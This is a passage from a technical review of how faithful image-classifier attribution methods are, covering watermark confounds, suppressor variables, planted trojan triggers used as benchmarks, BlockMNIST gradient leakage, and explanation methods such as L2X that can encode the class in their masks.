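The AUROC table gives some reason to doubt Clark and colleagues' claim that the attributions are largely independent of the model. Networks trained without the watermark scored 0.87 on balanced images and 0.85 on confounded ones, where mostly dogs carry the watermark. If the unfamiliar watermark had merely obscured the picture, the two scores should be about the same. The lower score on confounded images suggests that the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat". A faithful map would then mark the watermark, so the highest RIW values in the study may partly reflect its real influence on the networks.

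The balanced networks are a better control, because their AUROC stayed within one percentage point on all three test sets. This evidence is still indirect, since AUROC is computed over a whole test set and RIW for a single image. The most direct test of whether the maps reflect the model's behavior would be to measure how much the watermark changed each network's output and compare that change with the RIW. The researchers could have done this because they had both versions of every test image, but the paper does not report it.

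Taking absolute values also gives an area that counts towards "dog" the same RIW as one that counts equally strongly against it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, show that signed and absolute maps of the same prediction can highlight notably different regions. Signed scores might have separated the confounded networks, which the watermark pushes towards "dog", from the networks trained without it.

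The claim that salience drives explanations in general goes further than five methods can support. The study leaves out the plain gradient, LIME and Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM was the only method that did well on all three BAM scores. It also uses one type of small network per task and keeps each method's default settings.

The engineer still has a problem, though, because a watermark shows up in her map whether or not the network treats it as a cue. This fits the false alarms in the radiograph study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reasonably recommends such maps for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but considers them insufficient on their own to explain a model's internal computation.

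### An input that helps without predicting the label

The watermark's pixels may have been useful to the balanced networks even though the watermark carried no information about the animal. If the translucent logo covers a dog's ear, a network that detects the logo can subtract it and detect the ear more easily. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, like the bright edge around a dimmed photograph.

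Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the idea to two inputs. The label is y = z, which is either 1 or −1. The first input contains the label plus a disturbance, x₁ = z + s. The second contains only the disturbance, x₂ = s, which is independent of the label. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because it equals z exactly. If s is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four cases:

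| Label z | Disturbance s | x₁ | x₂ | Model output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model with only x₁ is right 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever x₁ is 0. A model with only x₂ is right 50% of the time, which is chance, and a model with both is always right.

The gradient gives the two inputs weights of 1 and −1, so they look equally important. x₂ also looks important in deletion tests, because removing it changes the output to z + s and raises the mean squared error from 0 to the variance of s. SHAP can give x₂ a higher score than x₁. For a linear model, its usual version multiplies each input's weight by the input's difference from its average. In the second row of the table, this gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂, which carries no information about the label, a score of 1.

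*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats such scores as errors and proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Otherwise, a doctor may reject a good model for giving weight to something unrelated to the disease, or mistake it for a symptom. For instance, if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

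The paper also examines what it means for a model to "use" a feature, and much of the dispute depends on this. If the disturbance itself changes, as when someone turns up the lights in a room, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same, but the same model's output changes if someone edits only x₂. Faithfulness concerns the inputs the model computes with, which include x₂.

The same disagreement exists over how SHAP should handle missing inputs. One version fills them in independently of the known inputs. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this version gives credit only to features the model uses. The other fills in values that normally accompany the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. The second version doesn't remove suppressors either. In the second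 row of the table, it splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂.

A method called Pattern does remove them. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the four cases above, this score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to more complicated models by applying a similar correction to local linear explanations such as LIME's. The corrected explanations better show which features are related to the label, but they leave out inputs that change the output.

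Someone looking for spurious correlations needs to know both whether the model uses a feature and whether the feature predicts the label. A faithful map helps only with the first question. To answer the second for a watermark, they can count how often it appears in each class. If it is equally common in all of them, the network may only be removing its effect, and correcting the network could make it worse.

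### Edge detectors as a baseline

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses images in which suppressors arise in a controlled way. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Neighbouring background pixels are unrelated when the noise is plain but correlated when it is smoothed, so with smoothed noise a pixel next to a block helps a network estimate and subtract the noise inside the block. The reference region covers only the blocks, so the benchmark deliberately counts attribution to suppressors as an error.

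The researchers tested 16 methods on three types of model. Smoothing the background made the scores worse in most cases. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge detector beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks: one with blocks at random positions and angles, and one in which the class depended on the combination of two blocks. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because a block on a smooth background is one of the few things in the picture that has edges. The researchers warn that the blocks in the first of these tasks are unusually conspicuous.

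An edge detector is nonetheless a useful baseline because it contains no information about the model. If a method can't beat it, the test gives no evidence that the method's maps add anything beyond what is already in the image. Resemblance to an edge map is weaker evidence against a method, since a network may well rely on edges. A method can also beat the edge detector without reflecting the model, by filling in whole objects.

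### Triggers planted in ImageNet

The watermark was a weak cue that the networks used alongside the animal. Planted triggers are much stronger cues. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan is a planted rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. They altered a small share of the training images, changed their labels to the target class, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

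| Type of trigger | Example | Training images altered per trojan | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur makes any image a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31% to 43% |

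Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry trigger made the network label a red wolf as a "goose". To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put the trigger on images of other classes without changing their labels. They blurred the borders of the patches so that the network would not just learn to detect a sharp outline.

To test feature attributions, they ran 16 methods on images that already contained a patch. They then calculated the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used 100 images and two networks, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same trojans, and again included an edge detector.

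Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP and Guided Backprop did no better than the edge detector on average, while the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling did somewhat better.

This is stronger evidence against these methods than the cat and dog results, because a patch that works more than 90% of the time leaves little doubt that the network relies on it. However, a faithful map that marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth would score poorly, because the score measures correlation with a mask of the whole 64 × 64 patch. Occlusion may have an advantage here because it scores areas instead of single pixels. Casper and colleagues note that it is known to struggle with very small or very large features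 and with sets of features. Like the husky experiment, the test lacks a comparison network that does not rely on the planted feature.

Yang and colleagues use triggers without needing the mask. They take an image with a trigger, select the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, and replace them with the corresponding pixels from the original image. If the selected pixels cover the trigger, the network should return to its original answer. The replacement pixels come from a real photograph, so the test image stays much closer to the training data than one with blanked-out pixels. Some of their triggers are also invisible to people and differ from image to image, so a map is unlikely to highlight them just because they are conspicuous.

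### Finding a trigger without an image of it

An attribution method can mark a fork only in a picture that contains one. Feature synthesis methods don't need such a picture, because they start from the target class and adjust an artificial image or patch until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. If the network has learned to associate forks with the class "cicada", the result may look like a fork.

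Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. The most successful family, robust feature-level adversaries, uses an image generator to make patches that fool the network in many different pictures. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, searches a collection of natural images for those the network represents most similarly to the generated patches, because people find real photographs easier to recognise.

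The researchers recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants saw ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method averaged 49%. Participants who saw all nine methods did best overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method was generally successful on the style trojans.

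Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis does "more with less" than attribution. This is plausible, since the synthesis methods had no images with the trigger, but the study tested the two kinds of method differently. It scored attribution methods on how closely they matched a mask of the trigger, and synthesis methods on how well they helped people choose from a list that included the right answer, which an engineer would not have. The researchers also point out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

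A follow-up competition came closer to her situation. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked entrants to beat the 49% and to identify four more, secret triggers in the same network. These were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked only 18% to 40% of the time. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, identified all four and set a new record on the original trojans with an improved image generator.

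So did *TextCAVs* (2024), a variant of TCAV that needs only a concept's name. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to convert the name into a direction in the network's activations. A user can test hundreds of words without collecting example images, which removes much of the work of listing suspects. Of the other three entries, two found three triggers and one found a single trigger. No entry solved the style trojans.

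The two entries that found everything also both use methods that can compare the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them. The comparison helps filter out features that any good network would associate with the class. Someone auditing a widely used type of network might have a clean version, but the engineer with the knee radiographs probably would not.

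Nobody appears to have repeated the 16-method comparison in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how these methods would perform on newer types of network. The closest recent experiment uses planted triggers to test rankings of training examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) adds a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each class has its own pattern, and each altered image gets the label of the next class. When a test image has a pattern, a good method should retrieve the training images from which the network learned to associate that pattern with a label.

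The paper's own method, InfoLoss, found nearly all of them and missed significantly fewer than any competing method. But it was statistically tied with RepSim on how high the first correct image appeared in the ranking. RepSim ranks training images by how similar their internal representations are to that of the test image. The problem is similar to the one with edge detectors. Images with the same trigger have similar internal representations, so a method can rank one of them near the top without estimating how any training image affected the prediction.

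## BlockMNIST: do gradients point to the features that separate the classes?

Clark and colleagues' watermark study left out the plain gradient, although Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop all build on it. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested it on its own in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Gradient maps rest on what they call assumption (A), that pixels with a larger absolute gradient matter more to the model's prediction. In the abstract, they instead describe the assumption as gradients highlighting "discriminative task-relevant features". The two versions differ when a model ignores an informative feature or responds to an uninformative one.

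### Keeping the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels

The test is a variant of ROAR. Shah and colleagues rank each image's pixels by gradient, keep only a share k of them and set the rest to zero. The predictive power of such a selection is the best accuracy that a given type of network can reach when it is trained and tested on the reduced images. DiffROAR compares two selections:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on the top-ranked share k − accuracy after retraining on the bottom-ranked share k.

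Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly 1 or −1. The label equals the first pixel, and the second is noise. At k = 50%, each reduced image keeps one pixel, and the other becomes 0.

| Ranking | Accuracy, top pixel kept | Accuracy, bottom pixel kept | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel always on top | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| A coin toss for each image | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Second pixel always on top | 50% | 100% | −50 points |

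The coin toss leaves the informative pixel in half of the images. The new network classifies all of those correctly and guesses on the rest. Shah and colleagues count a positive value as support for (A) and a negative value as a violation of it.

### Standard and adversarially trained networks

They applied the test to standard networks and to adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust, so that tiny changes to an image do not alter its answer. Before each update of the weights, an algorithm searches for the small change δ to a training image x that most increases the loss, and the network then learns from the changed image. The training minimises the average of

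max ℓ(x + δ, y) over all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the label. The budget ε limits either the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the size of the change as a whole (the ℓ2 norm).

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, standard training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | Close to a random ranking for most k | Positive |
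| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

For the standard ResNets, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Adversarial training with a larger budget ε raised DiffROAR on all four datasets. The violation was less clear for three other types of convolutional network, whose standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points at k = 20%, while their adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

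### A digit and a square patch

Nobody knows which pixels a network relies on in these photographs, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the pixels that separate the classes are known. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square patch of lines that looks the same in both classes. The order of the blocks is random, much as an object can appear anywhere in a photograph.

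Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. To check whether the networks relied on the patch, the researchers set every pixel in its block to zero, and almost no predictions changed. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The results were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

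Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. When the digit is at the bottom, the map also highlights the top block because other training images have a digit there.

They tested this hypothesis with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that marked only the digit, as the hypothesis predicts. These networks were right only about 55% of the time when the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, so they had learned to rely on the digit's position as well as its appearance. The researchers also ruled out leftover effects of the random starting weights, since the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before it and at least ten times larger.

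Leakage also affects methods other than the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, LRP and occlusion all marked both blocks for standard networks on BlockMNIST. They marked only the digit for adversarially trained networks and on BlockMNIST-Top, except that LRP still marked the patch for ResNet-18 in both cases. For the standard ResNet-18 on BlockMNIST, LRP sometimes marked only the patch.

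### A network that adds up five numbers

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. Each image has d blocks, and its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal yu*, where u* is a fixed pattern of length 1, and the blocks in the second half never contain it. Every block also contains random noise, scaled by a factor η smaller than 1/(10d).

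The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest value of y · f(x) as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size, where f(x) is the network's output. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every image, has the same non-zero size on each block in the first half and is zero on the second half.

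The proof constructs this classifier. Every block in the first half is equally likely to hold the signal. If a hidden unit gives two of these blocks different weights, replacing both weights with their average does not lower the unit's average score, but it makes the weights smaller overall. They can then be scaled back up to their original overall size to raise the score, so the best units weight all these blocks equally.

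The case with ten blocks of one number each and no noise shows what the network computes. One of the first five numbers equals the label, and all the others are 0. With φ(t) = max(0, t) and s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, the output is proportional to

φ(1 + s) − φ(1 − s),

which is 2s whenever s lies between −1 and 1. The network simply adds up the five numbers. If the third number is 1 and the rest are 0, a small change to the first number alters the output exactly as much as the same change to the third.

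The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training always finds it. In the experiments, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also had equal gradients for the five numbers.

The gradient describes this network correctly, but it doesn't identify the number that determined this particular image's classification. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would give all the credit to the third number, because the others equal the baseline. This doesn't work on BlockMNIST, because the patch contains bright lines, which differ from the baseline.

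### Why adversarial training removes the leakage

Adding up the numbers is a poor strategy against an attacker who can change each one by up to 0.35. Lowering all five by that amount brings the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training instead leads to a network with separate hidden units for each position. Position i then contributes an amount proportional to

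φ(3xᵢ − 1) − φ(−3xᵢ − 1),

which is zero for any xᵢ between −1/3 and 1/3. Under the same attack, the third number is 0.65 and contributes 0.95. The other four are −0.35 and contribute −0.05 each, so the total is 0.75 and the answer is still right. In the original image, the zeros lie in the flat part of the function, so only the third number has a gradient.

The researchers prove this last point about the gradient, but they don't prove that training produces such a network. Their experiments agree with the conjecture, since the gradients of the networks they trained against this attack highlighted only the digit that carried the signal. If the conjecture is right, the gradient becomes cleaner because the network computes a different function.

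Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a more general theory for networks with one hidden layer. They study a close variant of adversarial training in the limit of unlimited data, many hidden units and a shrinking budget. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, the training selects one that minimises

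average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity,

where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels and α is a positive constant. A penalty on such a sum tends to push many values to zero, which would explain why the maps are sparse.

This form of the penalty applies to ℓ∞ attacks. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments, training against ℓ2 attacks did not raise the gradients' Hoyer sparsity, one of their two sparsity measures. The BlockMNIST networks with clean maps were mostly trained against ℓ2 attacks, so a general tendency towards sparse gradients probably doesn't fully explain why the leakage disappears.

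### Is the marked patch a false alarm?

Shah and colleagues accept that the leakage seems natural in hindsight, since a digit in the other block would affect the output. They object that a reader of the map would take the patch for a reason behind the prediction. That is a good argument against using the map to find such reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the map is unfaithful.

The reliance check is too coarse to show that the standard networks ignored the patch. It counted changed predictions, and a network that is almost always right may be so confident that its score can drop noticeably without changing the predicted class. Occlusion, which measures changes in the score directly, also marked the patch. This suggests the patch had some influence, although covering part of an image can also cause unfamiliar behaviour. Both blocks would belong to the ground-truth region under Zhou and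 colleagues' criterion, because the digit can appear in either.

*Null importance* (2026) separates several senses in which a feature can be unimportant, including a marginal and a functional one. The patch is unimportant in the marginal sense because it has no statistical association with the label, but it may still be functionally important because the network's output may depend on its pixels.

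Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) ran a more informative check in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, using a similar dataset of digit images with the letter "A" added as a distractor. They put noise on either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. Noise on the letter changed the standard network's output less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. The cleaner maps therefore seem to reflect, at least in part, a real difference between the networks. A standard network's map that marks the distractor may reflect a weak but real dependence on it.

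### What DiffROAR says about the original network

DiffROAR has a further problem because it measures what a new network can learn from the selected pixels. Suppose a new network can reach 90% accuracy from a watermark alone and 95% from the animal alone, but the network being explained uses only the watermark. A faithful map ranks the watermark highest. If the top-ranked pixels cover just the watermark and the bottom-ranked pixels cover the animal, DiffROAR gives this faithful map a failing score of 90 − 95 = −5 points.

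Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of their test is its assumption that the retrained network learns the same features as the original. In support of this assumption, they cite studies in which networks of the same type learned similar features. They also concede that the test is useless when every pixel carries the same information. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) excludes ROAR from its benchmark because of the retraining step.

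The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are therefore good evidence against the abstract's version of (A), which concerns informative features, but weaker evidence against the version about the model's own prediction. Shah and colleagues also ran the comparison without retraining, which keeps the original network but tests it on unfamiliar images. The standard ResNets still violated (A), but the standard networks with two hidden layers satisfied it. Retraining therefore does not fully explain the ResNet result.

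The shape of the selection can also distort the scores. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained networks on black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels an explanation had selected. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the best masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. If an adversarially trained network's gradient traces the outline of a horse, a new network may recognise the horse from that outline without using the values of the selected pixels. This would raise DiffROAR for adversarially trained networks.

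Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but noisy pixels are probably easy to recognise too. ROAD, a method by Rong and colleagues, reduces the leak by filling each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which also makes retraining unnecessary. The BlockMNIST maps avoid both problems because the researchers inspected them directly.

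### Gradients that change while the predictions stay the same

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way to change them is to add the same function of the image to every logit (a class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities). If a network's logits are 3 and 1, adding ten times the brightness of a corner pixel to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. But the gradient of each logit now has a large value at that corner.

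This is a serious weakness of maps based on a single logit, but it doesn't explain Shah and colleagues' results. They repeated the DiffROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with gradients of the loss, which such an addition can't affect, and found the same pattern.

### Clearer maps of a less accurate network

The engineer with the knee radiographs can't use an adversarially trained network's clean map to find out what her existing standard network relies on. She could switch to a robust network, but it would probably be less accurate.

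Even an ideal classifier's gradients could point to spurious correlations. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these gradients point only to the signal, which they define as the part of an image that carries information about the class. That includes a hospital tag that predicts the label. If every part of the image carries some information about the class, the gradients could point anywhere in it. They also found that too much robustness training sharply reduces accuracy and makes the gradients less like what people expect to see.

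In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the faithfulness of plain gradient maps and people's reactions to them. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, where a higher score is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | ROAD, standard | ROAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
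| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

By this measure, adversarial training hardly changed the faithfulness of the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients improved more on the two photograph datasets, from 0.42 to 0.49 and from 0.33 to 0.40. These comparisons are rough, because a robust network may respond differently to missing pixels in general. Like ROAR, ROAD also tends to score blurry maps higher. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

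The human ratings changed much more. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for standard networks to 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 to 3.08, although the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

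## Sentences and masks rewarded for revealing the class

Researchers can train explanations to contain the features that separate the classes, rather than rely on a gradient to mark them. A second model predicts the class from the explanation alone, and a discriminability objective rewards explanations that make this prediction easier. Researchers have applied this objective to sentences about birds and to masks that reveal a few pixels of an image. In both cases, an explanation can earn a high reward without showing what the classifier relied on.

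### A sentence classifier as the judge

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that completes sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". They wanted the sentences to be true of the picture and to distinguish the species from similar ones. A white neck and a black back would fit either a western grebe or a Laysan albatross, but a red eye would fit only the grebe.

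Their dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences that people had written about it. An image classifier with an accuracy of 84% supplies the image features. From these features and the predicted species, a recurrent network generates the sentence one word at a time. Its training combines two terms:

- The relevance loss is the average of −log p(next word | earlier words, image, species), computed on the human sentences. It teaches the generator to write what people wrote.
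- The discriminative reward is p(C | w), where w is a whole sentence sampled from the generator and C is the correct species. The probability comes from a sentence classifier that reads w without the picture.

The generator minimises the relevance loss minus λ times the average reward, where λ sets the balance between the two. Gradients can't pass through the sampling of words, so the researchers use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that raises the log-probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward. If one sentence receives a reward of 0.6 and another 0.02, the update gives the first thirty times the weight.

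The researchers trained the sentence classifier on the human sentences and then froze it. It identified the correct species for only 22% of validation sentences, though that is still 44 times better than guessing among 200 species. Many human sentences, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, fit several species.

The table compares five models to separate the effects of the reward and the species label. CIDEr measures how much a generated sentence overlaps with the human sentences for the same image, with more weight on rare phrases. The class rank is the correct species' position when all 200 species are ranked by how closely their human sentences match the generated one.

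| Generator's input | Reward | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | No | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only | No | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and species | No | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image only | Yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image and species | Yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The reward made the sentences more specific. The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of the full system's sentences, compared with 22% for the image-only model without the reward. Hendricks and colleagues rightly don't use this as their main measure, because some of the models were trained to score well on it.

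The results in the last column are less impressive. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 images, where a mean rank of 3 would indicate no preference. The full system came first, but the species-only model came second. That model never receives the image and gives every bird of a species the same sentence, so its sentences can't explain why the classifier chose that species for a particular photograph. The bird watchers judged how well a sentence justified the species, which a field-guide description can do.

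Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "justification" explanations, which show how visible evidence fits a decision, from "introspection" explanations, which show how the model reached it. They call their own sentences justifications and did not aim for faithfulness, although a reader who sees the word "because" may well expect it.

### Checking the phrases against the picture

The sentences weren't always true of the picture either. In one test, the researchers gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", a colourful species, and the sentence included colours that the bird did not have. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues acknowledged in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) that the discriminative loss "only weakly" ties the named parts to the image. If most birds of a species have a red spot, the generator can be rewarded for mentioning one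 whether or not the picture shows it.

Their remedy is the phrase-critic, which Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, describe in full. It works in four steps:

1. The original generator samples 100 candidate sentences.
2. A program extracts phrases such as "red beak", and a localisation model finds the best-matching box in the image for each phrase and scores the match.
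3. The critic, a small recurrent network, combines the phrases, boxes and scores into one relevance score S for the sentence.
4. The system discards sentences that the generator considers too improbable, and picks the one with the highest S from the rest.

The critic learns from pairs made up of a true description and the same description with a detail changed, such as "black head" for "red head". The loss for a pair is max(0, S_false − S_true + 1), so it is zero only when the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one.

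Crowd workers then checked the sentences for 2,000 images. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the sentences that the critic chose, compared with 52% for the original system. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, 60% and 51%.) This is an improvement, but more than a third of the sentences still contained an error. One incorrect sentence described a red beak on a bird that had a black beak and was holding a red fruit.

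The critic compares the sentence with the picture but does not test whether the classifier used the parts that the sentence names. A sentence can therefore pass even if those parts did not affect the classifier's decision.

### A tag that no description mentions

None of these three papers planted a feature, so the following argument rests on how the system works, not on experimental results. Suppose every photograph of a cardinal carries a photographer's tag, no other photograph does, and the image classifier relies on the tag alone. The people who wrote the descriptions wrote about birds and never mentioned tags.

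The relevance loss then drives the probability of the word "tag" towards zero, because it never appears in a human sentence. The reward can't reverse this, because the sentence classifier learned from the same sentences and so hasn't learned to link the word to a class, and REINFORCE only strengthens sentences that the generator has sampled. The phrase-critic chooses among those samples, so it can't add the word either. The system would write that the bird is red with a black face, which is true, typical of cardinals and convincing, but isn't what the image classifier used.

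A second classifier that relied only on the bird would get much the same sentence. The two sentences might differ a little, because the generator takes its image features from the classifier. If someone pasted the tag onto a photograph of a blue jay, the first classifier would label it "cardinal" and the generator might produce a sentence describing the bird as red. A reader would then notice an error but would not learn that the tag caused it.

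Adding tags to the human descriptions would not solve the problem. The sentence classifier predicts the species and the tag predicts cardinals, so a sentence that mentions the tag would get the same reward whether or not the image classifier used the tag. If the image classifier ignored it, the sentence would be a false alarm.

### Masks that carry a code

A mask needs no vocabulary, so it can reveal a tag that nobody has described. L2X and INVASE, two methods from 2018 and 2019, train a pair of networks to produce such masks. The selector receives the whole image x and chooses a mask s, which says which pixels to reveal. The predictor receives only the revealed pixels and guesses the label y. The two networks together maximise the average of

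log q(y | pixels revealed by s) − λ × (number of pixels revealed),

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label. L2X fixes the number of pixels in advance instead of charging for each one. The labels can come from the dataset or from a model that someone wants to explain.

Hendricks and colleagues had frozen their sentence classifier, but here the predictor learns alongside the selector. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the two can therefore develop a code. With handwritten digits, for example, pixel position k could stand for digit k. When the selector recognises a 7, it reveals only the pixel at position 7. The predictor learns that a revealed pixel at position 7 means "7", which works even if that pixel has the same brightness in every image. The selector has done all the classification, and the mask conveys its answer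 without showing which pixels the answer was based on.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective rewards masks that encode the class. If the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution reveals at most one pixel. With D pixels, there are D + 1 masks that reveal at most one, which is enough to give each class its own mask. Revealing more pixels increases the penalty and can't improve a perfect prediction. When labels are uncertain, a mask can encode a set of class probabilities instead. A digit image with 784 pixels has 307,721 possible masks that reveal at most two.

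L2X behaved this way in practice. With only one pixel revealed per image, it classified digits with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all the pixels.

### The feature that decides which features matter

Joint training can also hide a feature that affects every answer. In one synthetic dataset, each example has 11 random numbers, x₁ to x₁₁. The probability of the label depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. Jethani and colleagues call x₁₁ a control-flow feature because it determines which of the other features matter.

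The selector can reveal x₁ and x₂ in the first case and x₃ to x₆ in the second. This choice identifies which rule applies, so the predictor doesn't need x₁₁. A second lemma shows that omitting x₁₁ gives a better value of the objective, since revealing it would add a penalty and no useful information. A hospital tag in a radiograph could have the same role as x₁₁. If a network used one rule to assess bone density in images with the tag and another in images without it, a mask could show different patches of bone in the two cases and leave the tag out.

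### Testing and training with random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate evaluator network. They train the evaluator on images in which each pixel is hidden with probability one half, so the pattern of hidden pixels carries no information about the class and the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. They then give it the images as masked by the selector. ROAR would miss masks that encode the class, because a network retrained on those masks can learn the code.

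REAL-X uses the same idea to fix the training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked images, and its selector learns to choose pixels that suit this predictor.

| Method | Digit accuracy, own predictor | Digit accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
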